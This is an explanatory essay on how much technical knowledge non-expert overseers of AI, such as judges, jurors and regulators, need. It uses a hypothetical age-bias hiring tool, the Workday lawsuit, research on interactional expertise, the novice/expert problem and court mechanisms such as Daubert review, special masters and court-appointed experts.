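# How Much Technical Understanding Non-Expert Overseers of AI Need

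## What does overseeing AI involve, and what does it mean to understand the technology?

Overseeing artificial intelligence means having the authority to approve, correct, judge or stop what an AI system or its maker does. Engineers hold some of that authority, but much of it belongs to people with no technical training: judges and jurors who hear lawsuits over AI, regulators, company directors who answer for its use, and office staff who must approve a system's output before it takes effect. All of them are overseers, and they deal with a wide range of subjects. For judges alone, Brookings' *How to improve technical expertise for judges in AI-related litigation* gives examples that include crashes of self-driving cars, cancers missed by a diagnostic program, and police searches prompted by a gunshot sensor.

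Few of these people have had much preparation. In December 2025, Northwestern University researchers sent a survey to a random sample of 502 US federal judges, and 112 answered. *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026), from Northwestern, reports that more than 60% of respondents had used an AI tool in their judicial work, while 45.5% said their court administration provided no AI training and another 15.7% were not sure. The exact figures deserve some caution because only about a fifth of the judges responded. Learning to use a chatbot is also different from learning to judge a dispute about one. Company boards seem no better prepared. Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 66% of directors said their boards had little or no knowledge or experience of AI.

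The law has begun to depend on what overseers understand. California's new privacy rules cover tools that make significant decisions about people without human involvement, and businesses already using such tools have until January 1, 2027 to comply, according to Akin Gump's *New California Regulations Regarding Employer Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the definition of human involvement, which requires a reviewer to know how to interpret and use the output, to analyse it together with any other relevant information, and to have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who approves scores without understanding them therefore does not count as human involvement under the rules.

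The EU's AI Act similarly requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The clause does not specify how much competence is necessary. The high-risk rules apply to recruitment tools from December 2, 2027, following a postponement in the summer of 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

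### A hiring tool, and some vocabulary

In a hypothetical case, a retail chain buys an AI tool that scores job applications, and its recruiters mostly interview the applicants with the highest scores. Several rejected applicants, all over forty, sue, saying the tool marks older people down. The vendor answers that its tests show no discrimination.

This case resembles a real lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in 2023. Job applicants accuse Workday, which makes personnel software, of screening people out by race, sex, age and disability. Workday calls the claims false and said in a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) that it rigorously tests its products "to confirm our tools do not harm protected groups". It also said in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* that its customers keep full control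 of their hiring, which would make the employers' recruiters the first overseers. Judge Rita Lin let most of the claims go ahead in June 2026, but the court has not yet decided whether the software discriminates.

An investigator who opened up such a tool would find *source code*, the instructions that programmers write and other programmers can read line by line. But the score comes from a *trained model*, a very large set of numbers. A training program sets these numbers by adjusting them repeatedly until the model's outputs fit a body of examples, such as past applications and the hiring decisions that followed. The source code can show how the training ran, but it generally cannot show why one fifty-year-old got a low score, and it is very unlikely to contain a line that rejects people over forty.

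So people learn about a model largely by testing it. In a *model evaluation*, someone gives the model chosen inputs, such as pairs of applications that differ only in the year of graduation, and measures the outputs against a standard. An *AI audit* is broader. Someone independent of the maker examines the system or the company against stated criteria, and may use evaluations, documents and interviews. The vendor's tests in the hiring case are evaluations but not an audit, because the vendor ran them itself.

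An *expert witness* may give opinions in court, while an ordinary witness may generally report only what they saw or heard. In US lawsuits, each side usually chooses and pays its own expert, called a party expert. The expert writes a report, and the other side's lawyers question the expert under oath before trial. If the judge decides the testimony is sound enough for a jury to hear, those lawyers cross-examine the expert at trial. Judges can also bring in neutral help, such as special masters, court-appointed experts and technical advisors.

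Much of what we know about how courts cope with technology comes from patent cases. A *patent claim* is one of the numbered sentences at the end of a patent that define what its owner can stop others from making, using or selling. If a claim covers a device that "ranks documents by relevance", the outcome of the case may depend on what "relevance" means. The judge's ruling on that meaning is called claim construction.

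### Seven tasks

An overseer who handled the hiring dispute from start to finish would have to do seven things: frame the question, obtain access and evidence, test the evidence, choose between experts, judge the case against a legal or policy standard, design a remedy, and check compliance. The order is loose, because a discovery about the evidence often means revisiting the question.

*Framing the question* is hard because "Is the tool biased?" can't be answered until someone specifies against whom, compared with whom, in which version and for which jobs. In the Workday case, the age claim went forward as a group action in May 2025 because, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reported, the applicants had alleged one unified policy, the use of Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants". More than 15,000 people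 have since joined. Workday disputed that framing in court filings of November 10, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company says that two different companies built the three features in dispute, that the features use different training data, and that each customer activates and configures them itself. Whether that makes one system or thousands is partly an engineering question. Judge Lin will hear argument on the motions in March 2027.

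Then someone has to *obtain access and evidence*. The applicants in the invented case need to know which version of the model scored them. They will also want the scores, the applications, the vendor's test reports and perhaps the model itself, some of which the vendor will call a trade secret. The overseer decides what the vendor must hand over. Judge Lin, for example, ordered Workday to reveal which employers had used one of its AI tools, as People Matters' *Workday ordered to name customers who used AI hiring tech* reported. Evidence missing at this stage can hurt the case later. Workday now argues that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained through the lawsuit contains no ages.

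*Testing the evidence* means working out whether a result supports what its owner says it supports. Suppose the vendor's report says that the tool passed 38% of older applicants and 38% of younger ones. Both figures can be accurate while older people do worse in every kind of job:

| | Older applicants passed | Younger applicants passed |
|---|---|---|
| Shop-floor jobs | 360 of 800 (45%) | 260 of 400 (65%) |
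| Head-office jobs | 20 of 200 (10%) | 120 of 600 (20%) |
| All jobs | 380 of 1,000 (38%) | 380 of 1,000 (38%) |

The gap disappears from the total because the older applicants in this example mostly apply for jobs where the tool passes a higher share of every age group. To see the gap, an overseer would have to think to ask for the results broken down by job, or hear from someone who had.

Suppose the applicants' expert presents that table in court. The vendor's expert replies that the older shop-floor applicants had less recent experience, and that the gap closes once the analysis accounts for this. The applicants' expert answers that "recent experience" is partly a stand-in for age. Both experts have doctorates and were paid for their work. *Choosing between experts* means deciding whom to believe, and on which points, when they disagree about a field the overseer does not know.

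*Deciding against a legal or policy standard* is different from measuring what a system does. A statistician can measure a gap of twenty percentage points, but a judge or agency must decide whether the law forbids it and whether the employer's need for experienced staff excuses it. The legal and technical questions do overlap. Judge Lin refused to dismiss a claim that Workday's software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in their employment history. Whoever rules on that claim will need to know both what disability law prohibits and what the software does with an employment gap.

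If the applicants win, the judge must *design a remedy*. An order to delete age from the tool's inputs may change almost nothing, because the year of graduation gives much the same information. An order to retrain the model might close the gap between age groups but open one between men and women. The judge could instead make recruiters read every rejected application, which is expensive and works only if they read carefully.

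Some months later, the vendor reports that it has done what the court ordered. *Checking compliance* means finding out whether the employers are running the new model and whether the gap has closed. Someone may have to check again after each update.

A judge sitting without a jury could face all seven tasks, while jurors mostly weigh evidence and experts that other people present. The recruiter who approves the tool's shortlist tests and decides on a small scale many times a day, which is harder than it looks, even for someone who knows the subject. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating.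 The study draws on an earlier account in which effective oversight requires the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over one's own conduct (which a tired reviewer lacks), and the intention to do the job properly. Knowledge is only one of these four conditions, and more of it will not help a reviewer who has no power to change the result.

### Three levels of understanding

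People who say that an overseer "must understand the technology" can mean very different things. *Lay knowledge* is what an educated person knows without training in the field. *Practitioner's knowledge* is the ability to do the technical work oneself, such as reading the vendor's source code or designing the test that the vendor should have run. *Working knowledge*, which falls between the two, is enough command of a field's vocabulary and reasoning to follow and question its experts, but not to do their work.

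Harry Collins and Robert Evans, two sociologists at Cardiff University, argue that this middle level is a real form of expertise. They call it "interactional expertise", in contrast to the "contributory expertise" of people who do a field's work. People acquire it by talking with specialists for a long time. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) describes it as the expertise used in peer review and on review committees, where people routinely judge work that they could not have done. Collins had watched such committees discuss the search for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that massive colliding objects send out. The members only talked at those meetings, and nobody ran an experiment or did a calculation.

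The first test subject was Collins, a sociologist who had spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists but could not build their apparatus or do their calculations. *Studies of Expertise and Experience* (Collins, 2016) describes how a physicist sent seven technical but non-mathematical questions to Collins and another specialist. Nine more specialists then read both sets of answers and tried to identify the sociologist. Seven could not tell, and two thought Collins was the physicist. Small experiments with other groups had similar results. Blind people, who spend their lives talking with sighted people, passed as sighted far more often than sighted people passed as blind (86% versus 13%).

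Collins (2016), in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, reports a more elaborate test from 2015, with eight new questions and more people answering. Markers who did not know who had written what gave each answer up to four points, for a maximum of 32. The average totals were these:

| Who answered | Marks from four specialists | Marks from two social scientists new to the subject |
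|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists in the same department | 19 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

The low score of the astronomers and astrophysicists is perhaps the most useful result for anyone choosing overseers. They worked in a field close to the specialists' own, yet scored barely higher than the social scientists. Likewise, an engineering degree does not by itself give a director working knowledge of machine learning.

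These experiments are weak evidence. The main subject is also the theory's author, a handful of people did the marking, and being able to talk like a physicist is not the same as being able to make good decisions about physics. Collins does have some evidence on the last point. When he marked the answers himself, he also separated the specialists from the rest, giving them 23 against 13 and 11. But he marked the specialists too low because his knowledge was out of date, which ought to worry an overseer in a fast-moving field. He was sure that the physicists were wrong about why one might build a detector underground. His explanation had been correct ten years earlier, but physicists had since changed their minds, and he had been attending about one meeting a year.

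Collins thought he could repair most lapses of that kind with a short conversation, but knowing whom to take seriously was harder to recover. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber published a paper that claimed to link gravitational waves with bursts of gamma rays. To an outsider, it looked like work that might win a Nobel prize. Collins asked people in the field about the paper and found that he was the only one who had read it. Weber had lost so much credibility that specialists ignored it. A reader could not have learned this from the paper itself, which is why Collins and Evans rank knowledge gained only from reading journals well below interactional expertise.

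Few judges or directors will spend years among machine-learning researchers. They can gain enough working knowledge to handle the questions that one case or product raises, which is narrower than what Collins had at his peak, and probably has to be. Collins later relied on similarly limited knowledge when he wrote about how physicists confirmed a detection, after he had lost track of how the detectors worked. But he already had decades of contact with the field. The two social scientists in the right-hand column of the table had none, and they gave 19 marks to the specialists and 19 to the social scientists.

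## Can a layperson tell which of two experts is right?

A judge who hears two specialists contradict each other may be no better placed than the two social scientists who gave physicists and non-physicists the same marks. Courts once picked jurors for their knowledge of a trade, or called in skilled people to advise the court. By 1901 they mostly let each side bring its own experts. That year Learned Hand, a young lawyer who later became one of the best-known judges in the United States, asked in the *Harvard Law Review* how jurors could choose between two statements that both rest on experience they lack. Courts need experts, he wrote, "just because" jurors "are incompetent for such a task." Cheng (2022), in *The Consensus Rule*, finds the same problem in a saying of the ancient philosopher Anacharsis, who held that non-experts cannot judge skill because they do not know what skill is.

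Step by step, the argument runs like this:

1. A court hears an expert only on a question that the judge and jury cannot answer from their own knowledge.
2. When two experts contradict each other on that question, at least one of them is wrong.
3. To work out which one, a person has to weigh the experts' reasons, and that takes knowledge of the field.
4. The judge and jury lack that knowledge, which is why they needed experts.
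5. So the judge and jury cannot work out which expert is wrong.

In a 1998 *Yale Law Journal* article, the legal philosopher Scott Brewer argued that the US Constitution's guarantee of due process includes "intellectual due process", which Dillon's *Expertise on Trial* (2018) explains as meaning that whoever decides a case must be competent to interpret expert testimony and apply it rationally. *No Need to Toss a Coin* states the underlying norm that a decision with no rational basis in knowledge has no legal justification. On this view, a judge who picks the right expert by luck has still wronged the losing side.

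Saks (2023) calls falling back on credibility "more of an illusion than a solution", though lawyers often say that juries assess credibility all the time. Jurors are better equipped to judge an eyewitness than an expert. A juror knows what it is like to see a car run a red light and can ask whether the witness was close enough to see it, but has no comparable sense of what it is like to test a statistical model.

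### What a novice can go on

The philosopher Alvin Goldman thought the third premise was too strong, because a novice who cannot judge the claims may still find reasons to trust one expert over the other. *Experts* (Goldman 2001) lists five sources of evidence: the arguments themselves, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other experts' appraisals, interests and biases, and track records.

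The hiring dispute gives all five a fair test. The vendor's expert puts the gap among shop-floor applicants down to recent experience, which the applicants' expert calls partly a stand-in for age. Suppose the vendor's expert produces these figures:

| Shop-floor applicants | Older applicants passed | Younger applicants passed |
|---|---|---|
| With recent experience | 240 of 320 (75%) | 240 of 320 (75%) |
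| Without recent experience | 120 of 480 (25%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |
| All | 360 of 800 (45%) | 260 of 400 (65%) |

A judge can check this arithmetic, and both experts are right about the numbers. The tool passes older and younger applicants with the same experience at the same rate. The overall gap exists because 80% of the younger applicants have recent experience and only 40% of the older ones do. The experts actually disagree about whether the tool should count recent experience. That depends on whether recent experience predicts good work on a shop floor, which someone could test, and on what the law lets an employer count, which is the judge's area of expertise.

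Goldman calls a statement "esoteric" if only a specialist can check it and "exoteric" if a novice can, so the arithmetic is exoteric. Good questioning can make some esoteric disputes exoteric, as it does here, but often it can't. If the vendor's expert had adjusted for thirty characteristics at once, the judge could not have told whether those were the right thirty or whether the method suited the data.

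Goldman suggests that a novice who can't assess two experts' answers can still watch how the argument goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other repeatedly fails to, the first probably knows more. Debate, a procedure in which two AI systems argue opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do, rests on the same hope. But Goldman warns that a well-coached witness can look better informed than an honest one, and notes Brewer's point that people pay high prices for a convincing manner. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, goes further and expects well-prepared debaters to look better than real experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. Kaplan (2005), in *Experts in the Courthouse*, a speech by a federal judge in New York, cites a survey in which 84% of lawyers said that how adamantly an expert supported their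 position was an important consideration in choosing one.

Now suppose the vendor brings four more statisticians, who all say the tool is fair. Goldman shows with some probability theory that they may add nothing. How far an expert's statement should move a listener depends on how likely the expert is to make it if it is true, divided by how likely the expert is to make it if it is false. Say an expert would call a fair tool fair 80% of the time, and would call an unfair tool fair 40% of the time. The ratio is 2, so a judge who began at even odds should now put the odds at 2 to 1 that the tool is fair. For the second expert, the ratio that matters is:

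P(second says fair | first says fair, and the tool is fair) ÷ P(second says fair | first says fair, but the tool is unfair)

If the second expert reached an opinion separately, with the same accuracy, the ratio is 2 again, and five such experts bring the odds to 32 to 1. If the second expert merely follows the first, and would follow just as readily when the first is wrong, the ratio is 1, and the odds stay at 2 to 1 however many followers testify. Someone who follows the first expert only 40% of the time also adds nothing, as long as that rate is the same whether the first expert is right or wrong.

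Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that this principle does not hold in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle is open to doubt, since people choose whom to follow, and a statistician may have good reason to follow a particular colleague. But this helps little in a lawsuit, where the vendor chose all five experts and may have consulted twenty to find them. Haack, in *Trials & tribulations*, quotes the US Supreme Court's 1858 remark that opposite opinions from professed experts "may be obtained in any amount".

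Judging independence may itself take expertise. Levy points out that scientists routinely rely on one another, and that how much reliance is healthy varies by specialty. An outsider can't easily tell a sound consensus from groupthink. Still, the judge in the hiring case can ask, without knowing any statistics, whether each of the five experts tested the tool or four of them just read the first one's report. The judge can also ask whether they all used data that the vendor had selected. In either case, the five opinions may rest on one piece of evidence. A flaw in a method that all five learned at university would be much harder to find.

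Goldman regards credentials as another kind of agreement, because a university that awards a doctorate is vouching that its holder knows what the field considers basic. Credentials help to weed out impostors, but they don't help a layperson choose between two experts who both have doctorates, and a credential in a neighbouring field may be worth little, as Collins's astronomers showed. US courts set a fairly low bar for credentials but sometimes consider whether they match the case. Dillon mentions one court that would not let a blood specialist testify about a disease of the spinal cord, and another that turned away an expert on paved-road bicycle races from a case about mountain biking. In the hiring case, a judge might reasonably ask whether either statistician has ever studied recruitment. The opinions of close colleagues would be more informative than any certificate, but they tend to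 circulate in conversation. Gravitational-wave physicists knew to ignore Joe Weber's 1996 paper, but a judge could not have learned this from his credentials.

*Interests and biases* are easier for an outsider to see. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that difference may come from companies choosing to study more promising drugs, but a reader could still have learned something from the sponsor alone. Kaplan gives a cruder example from lawsuits over lung disease. A radiologist first testified that 1,807 people had conditions consistent only with asbestosis and not with silicosis, then found evidence of silicosis in the same 1,807 when they sued over silicosis. A layperson needs no medical training to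 see the problem. In the hiring case, though, each side pays its own expert, so the judge learns to be wary of both and is no closer to choosing. A bias shared by a whole field would be even harder to notice.

Goldman thinks *track records* may be the best evidence, because a claim that only specialists can assess today may become obvious later. Hardly anyone can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. A person who keeps getting such predictions right must know something. Goldman admits, however, that a juror has no opportunity to look up the experts' records. With hiring tools, even the records may mislead, because the employer never sees how the rejected applicants would have done the job. A statistician who wrongly approved ten earlier tools may therefore have a spotless reputation. The judge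 could create a small track record by asking both experts to predict, in writing, how the tool will score a few hundred pairs of applications that neither has seen, and then having someone run the test. A good prediction would show who understands the tool's behaviour, but not whether it is fair to count recent experience.

Levy accepts that people use evidence of these kinds, often successfully, but argues that it mainly helps them extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones. People who have no idea whom to trust, or who already trust the wrong sources, cannot use it to work out whom to trust, because applying it properly takes the expertise they lack. That seems right about a person reading about climate science on the internet. A court is in a stronger position because it can order people to hand over data, disclose their fees and answer questions under oath, though it still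 needs someone who knows which data to ask for.

### Teach the judge, or have the judge defer

In 1993 two legal scholars, Ronald Allen and Joseph Miller, described two ways out of Hand's puzzle. An expert can *educate* the judge and jury until they can decide the question themselves, which makes the fourth premise false. Or the judge and jury can *defer*, accepting an expert's conclusion without deciding the technical question.

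American law mostly claims to educate jurors. Cheng quotes Oklahoma's standard instructions, which tell jurors in criminal cases that they need not "surrender" their own judgment to a witness because of the witness's training. Allen (2013) continued to defend this ideal in *The Conceptual Challenge of Expert Evidence*, arguing that trials are mostly educational events and that the people who find the facts should be able to understand the evidence, deliberate about it and reach rational conclusions. Beecher-Monas (2000), in *Intellectual Due Process*, gives the ideal practical support by offering judges some basic scientific principles and a five-step framework for applying them.

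Cheng, who teaches law at Vanderbilt University and has a doctorate in statistics, thinks it is hopeless to try to educate judges and jurors in the time a trial allows. They may not need 10,000 hours to learn a field, Cheng writes, "but they surely need more than 10". In the experiments Cheng cites, judges admitted expert evidence just as often when the study behind it was invalid as when it was valid. Cheng would therefore have a jury decide whether the relevant scientific community believes that a drug causes a disease, rather than whether it does. Each side could still call experts, who would testify about what their field thinks.

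The most obvious objection is that a court which does this has given its job to someone else. Cheng replies that deferring to people who know more is sensible and unavoidable, and that it already happens in parts of the law. Jurors in medical malpractice cases, for example, defer to doctors on the standard of care. A second objection is that the rule would favour established opinion over correct new theories. Cheng denies that it is too conservative. A lay court has trouble telling a neglected discoverer from a crank, but the first people to suffer a new kind of harm would bear the burden of waiting for a consensus.

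Lay people may also find it hard to tell what a field believes. Two experts who disagree about a drug can disagree just as firmly about what toxicologists think of it, which leaves a lay person facing Hand's puzzle again. Robert Evans, the sociologist who worked with Collins on interactional expertise, takes this problem seriously in a reply to Cheng. Evans wants judges to keep holding pretrial hearings, but to use them to identify the consensus and then decide which experts may testify and how much weight they deserve. *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise* (Caudill, Collins and Evans, 2024) continues that constructive criticism. Schachtman Law's *Further Thoughts on Cheng's Consensus Rule* is less friendly, and objects that four Supreme Court decisions and a revision of the evidence rules that Congress ratified all endorsed the screening of experts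 by judges. That is a good argument about what the law is, but it doesn't show that judges are good at screening.

In the hiring case, Cheng's rule would settle only part of the dispute. Statisticians agree that an overall figure can hide a gap within each kind of job, so the vendor could no longer base its defence on the matching 38% figures. But no scientific community has a view on whether this particular tool treats older people unfairly. Perhaps six people outside the company have examined it, and one side or the other is paying each of them. The rule works best on questions that many independent scientists have already studied, and they have rarely studied a newly updated commercial model.

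Another approach is to make the decision-maker an expert. Brewer favoured a "two-hat" solution, in which the person with the legal authority also has the scientific training. Dillon objects that no judge can be trained in every science that comes before a court, and instead proposes adding an office of scientists to the federal courts, with power to decide technical questions before trial.

### Judges disagree about it too

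Judges David Bazelon and Harold Leventhal had much the same argument in 1976, in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*. The US Environmental Protection Agency had ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol, and a maker of lead additives challenged the evidence that the lead endangered health. A federal appeals court in Washington narrowly upheld the order. Bazelon and Leventhal both voted with the majority but wrote separate opinions on how judges should review such decisions.

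Bazelon thought it "dangerously unreliable" for technically illiterate judges to review mathematical and scientific evidence. He wanted judges to review the agency's procedure instead, making sure that it disclosed its evidence, let opponents challenge it and explained its reasoning, so that scientists and the public could find the mistakes. Leventhal answered that Congress had told the courts to check whether agencies act rationally, and that judges must acquire whatever technical background this takes. He thought judges should be slow to overrule an agency but still had to examine the substance of its decisions.

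In the hiring case, a judge who followed Bazelon would ask whether the vendor had released its test data and whether the applicants' expert could run other tests. A judge who followed Leventhal would also learn enough about pass rates to ask for the results for each job. Bazelon's method works well when a competent opponent is looking for mistakes. If the applicants could afford only a weak expert, the gap might never come up, even if the procedure were followed perfectly. The Supreme Court later made Bazelon's approach harder to use against federal agencies, ruling in *Vermont Yankee* (1978) that courts generally may not impose procedures beyond those the law requires.

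The Supreme Court took up the question for expert witnesses in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness caused birth defects. For seventy years many courts had asked whether an expert's method had "general acceptance" in its field, which was largely a rule of deference. The Court held that Federal Rule of Evidence 702 had replaced that test, as *Admitting Doubt* (2010) recounts. Trial judges now had to decide for themselves whether an expert's reasoning was scientifically valid before a jury could hear it. The majority was confident they could, and suggested four things to consider:

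- falsifiability, meaning whether a test could show the theory to be wrong
- peer review and publication
- the method's known error rate, and the standards that govern its use
- general acceptance, which survived as one consideration among several

Chief Justice William Rehnquist agreed that the old test was gone but doubted the rest of the ruling. He observed that scientific method and validity lie outside judges' expertise (Hess 2001, *Judges Cooperating with Scientists*). He said he did not know what it meant for a theory's scientific status to depend on its falsifiability, and suspected that some other judges would not know either. He also saw nothing in the rule that required judges to become "amateur scientists". When the case went back to the appeals court, the judges there described themselves as "largely untrained in science and certainly no match for" the witnesses they had to assess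 (quoted in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*). Rule-makers have proposed applying the same standards to AI output, so the standards may soon matter for evidence with no human expert behind it.

Sophia Gatowski and colleagues put Rehnquist's suspicion to the test in *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001), a survey of 400 state trial judges. Most of the judges supported the screening role that *Daubert* gave them. The researchers also asked how the judges would apply each of the four criteria, and graded the answers for understanding:

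| *Daubert* criterion | Judges who showed a clear understanding |
|---|---|
| Falsifiability | 5% |
| Error rate | 4% |
| Peer review | 71% |
| General acceptance | 82% |

The judges did well on the two criteria that let them rely on what other scientists think, and very badly on the two that require some understanding of the science. Many of them were probably deferring, then, under a rule that required them to decide for themselves. The survey is 25 years old, and a judge with a real case has lawyers to explain what an error rate is. But the concept is not obscure, and it matters in the hiring case, where somebody should ask how often the vendor's test would miss a real gap. *Epistemic Exceptionalism* (2019) argues that judges also overestimate their own abilities, and that this is one reason they decline to appoint independent experts.

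### A proof that nobody has to follow

In mathematics, people can sometimes rely on a result without following the reasoning or trusting whoever produced it. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI system's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in computer science, along with a version that the proof-checking program Lean can read. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the release in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

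A proof written for Lean spells out every step in a formal language. A small program at Lean's core, the kernel, uses fixed rules to check that each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof. The author's credentials and motives make no difference, and neither does the number of mathematicians who agree. Someone who trusts the kernel can accept the result without understanding any of the steps.

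But Lean checks a proof only against the statement somebody typed in, so a person still has to make sure that the statement is the right one. The Unique Games Conjecture concerns puzzles made of linked points, where the solver gives each point a colour and the colour at one end of a link fixes the only colour allowed at the other. Very roughly, the conjecture is that no fast method can tell puzzles in which some colouring satisfies nearly all the links from puzzles in which every colouring fails on nearly all of them. If the formal statement had "half the links" in place of "nearly all" in the first part, it would be a weaker result that mathematicians proved in 2018. With "all the links", the problem becomes easy, because the colour of one point determines the rest, link by link. Lean would accept a valid proof of the weaker statement, so somebody has to read the formal statement and its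 definitions, compare them with the conjecture, and check that the proof relies on no extra assumptions. This takes real knowledge of the field, though far less than following the whole proof.

The vendor in the hiring case might offer a computer-checked proof that its program never reads an applicant's date of birth. Even if the proof is flawless, the tool could still use the year of graduation, which indicates age. "The tool does not discriminate" also has no single formal meaning. If it means that the tool passes equal shares of older and younger applicants overall, the claim is true, because the tool passes 38% of each group. If it means equal shares within each kind of job, the claim is false. If it means equal shares among shop-floor applicants with the same recent experience, the claim is true. A judge can see that these claims differ without knowing statistics, but has to decide which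 of them the law is about.

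## What expert help can a court call on, and how much of the decision does each kind take over?

Suppose the judge in the hiring case has heard both statisticians and still can't tell whether recent experience predicts good work on a shop floor. A US federal judge in that position can refer part of the case to a special master, appoint a neutral expert witness, or hire a technical advisor to explain things in private. *Counsel Courts Keep* (Hartman and Krevans, 2013) compares the three in patent cases and observes that the formal rules grow stricter as the judge hands over more authority. Special masters work under a detailed rule of procedure, court-appointed experts under a short rule of evidence, and technical advisors under no written rule. An expert witness has no power to decide the case, but may still settle it if everyone trusts the testimony.

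### Special masters

A special master comes closest to being a substitute judge. Under Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a master can hold hearings, compel people to give evidence and issue orders, and usually then sends the judge a report with recommended rulings. Both sides can argue before the master and object to the report, and they pay the master's fees. Before appointing a master, the judge must hear from both sides, and the candidate must disclose any ground for disqualification.

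If both sides consent, a judge can refer almost anything to a master. Without consent, the judge can refer difficult calculations of damages, as well as work before or after the trial that no available judge could handle effectively and on time. A master can try other issues only if there is an "exceptional condition" and no jury.

Courts have mostly refused to treat complexity, including baffling technology, as an exceptional reason to send a case to a master. In *La Buy v. Howes Leather* (1957), a judge with a crowded calendar had sent two antitrust suits with nearly a hundred plaintiffs to a master for trial. The Supreme Court held that neither the backlog nor the complexity justified this, and thought complex cases needed an experienced judge more than simple ones did. In *Stauble v. Warrob* (1992), a shareholder's suit against fellow directors, a federal appeals court in Boston held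 that a judge may not make the parties accept a master's trial of the basic question of liability, because the Constitution gives that decision to judges. It rejected the trial judge's justification that liability and damages were too intertwined to separate.

The best-known dispute over these limits concerned software. In 1997 the US government accused Microsoft of breaking an earlier settlement by requiring computer manufacturers that wanted Windows 95 to take its browser, Internet Explorer, too. The settlement banned such conditions but allowed Microsoft to develop "integrated products". Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson appointed Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, as special master. The Harvard Crimson's *Court Dismisses Lessig From Case* describes the job as sifting technical evidence, but in his order Jackson also asked Lessig to propose findings of fact and conclusions of law.

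Microsoft (1997) complained that it had been unable to check candidates for bias, and cited Lessig's own writings to show why that mattered. It later accused Lessig of favouring Netscape, its browser rival, citing e-mails he had sent to the company. The Department of Justice answered that Microsoft had no plausible claim of bias and that exceptional conditions justified the appointment. An appeals court halted Lessig's work on February 2, 1998 (Microsoft, 1998).

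That court, the D.C. Circuit (1998), ended the appointment for good in June, without ruling on the accusation of bias. The judges pointed out that the settlement was in plain English, and that its meaning was uncertain because nobody could be sure what the two sides had intended. This is a common problem with contracts, and resolving it takes no engineering knowledge. The judges also doubted that complexity helps to justify a referral at all. In a case that did involve "deep technological mysteries", they preferred an expert witness whom both sides could cross-examine to a "vice-judge".

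The same ruling reduced how much technology a judge would need to understand. The majority thought courts were poorly equipped to evaluate software design. Under their reading of the settlement, Microsoft only had to claim plausibly that combining the products itself brought some advantage that manufacturers and customers could not get by combining them. Applying that test, they wrote, "does not require a software expert". Judge Patricia Wald agreed about Lessig but wanted a more demanding test, which would weigh the benefits of the combination against evidence of a separate market for browsers. She thought judges could manage this with the help of consumer surveys and experts, and objected to "judicial abdication in the face of complexity". The majority's test is easier for a lay judge because it gives the software's maker the benefit of most doubts.

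Masters have less formal power now than Lessig would have had. In 1998 a judge sitting without a jury had to accept a master's findings of fact unless they were clearly wrong. Since a 2003 revision, the judge generally has to decide objections afresh, unless the parties agree otherwise. Hartman and Krevans still worry about how thorough this review is. A judge who appointed a master because the technology was unfamiliar will find it just as unfamiliar when the report arrives, and perhaps more so than if the judge had done the work.

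The concern is greatest in patent cases. Judges in those cases use masters most often for claim construction, according to a 2009 study that Hartman and Krevans cite. The construction frequently decides who wins, yet Rule 53 lets a judge refer it to a master over a party's objection. The master may not know much about the invention either, since most masters are lawyers and those with technical training often have only a bachelor's degree. Judges have more freedom to appoint masters after a ruling, to check that the losing side obeys it, though in Microsoft's later antitrust case a technical committee did that job.

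### Court-appointed experts

A court-appointed expert, by contrast, takes over none of the decision, because the judge or jury can reject the expert's whole opinion. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 706, the judge can ask the parties for names or choose someone else, and must explain the expert's duties to everyone. The expert has to tell both sides about any findings, answer any questions they ask under oath before trial, and face cross-examination after testifying. In most civil cases, the parties pay the expert in shares set by the judge.

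The usual worry about court-appointed experts is that jurors won't feel free to disagree with them. In *Monolithic Power v. O2 Micro* (2009), a patent case in which the parties' experts sharply disagreed, the trial judge appointed a neutral expert and told the jury, but instructed jurors not to give the opinion extra weight because the expert was independent. On appeal, the losing side argued that jurors see such experts as "anointed, not appointed". The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals nationwide, admitted to some unease but held that Congress had already rejected this argument when it approved the rule on court-appointed experts. It also noted that the jury had not entirely followed the expert. A judge can avoid the problem by not telling the jury about the appointment, but then jurors won't know that one of the three experts has no client, which they might reasonably want to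 consider.

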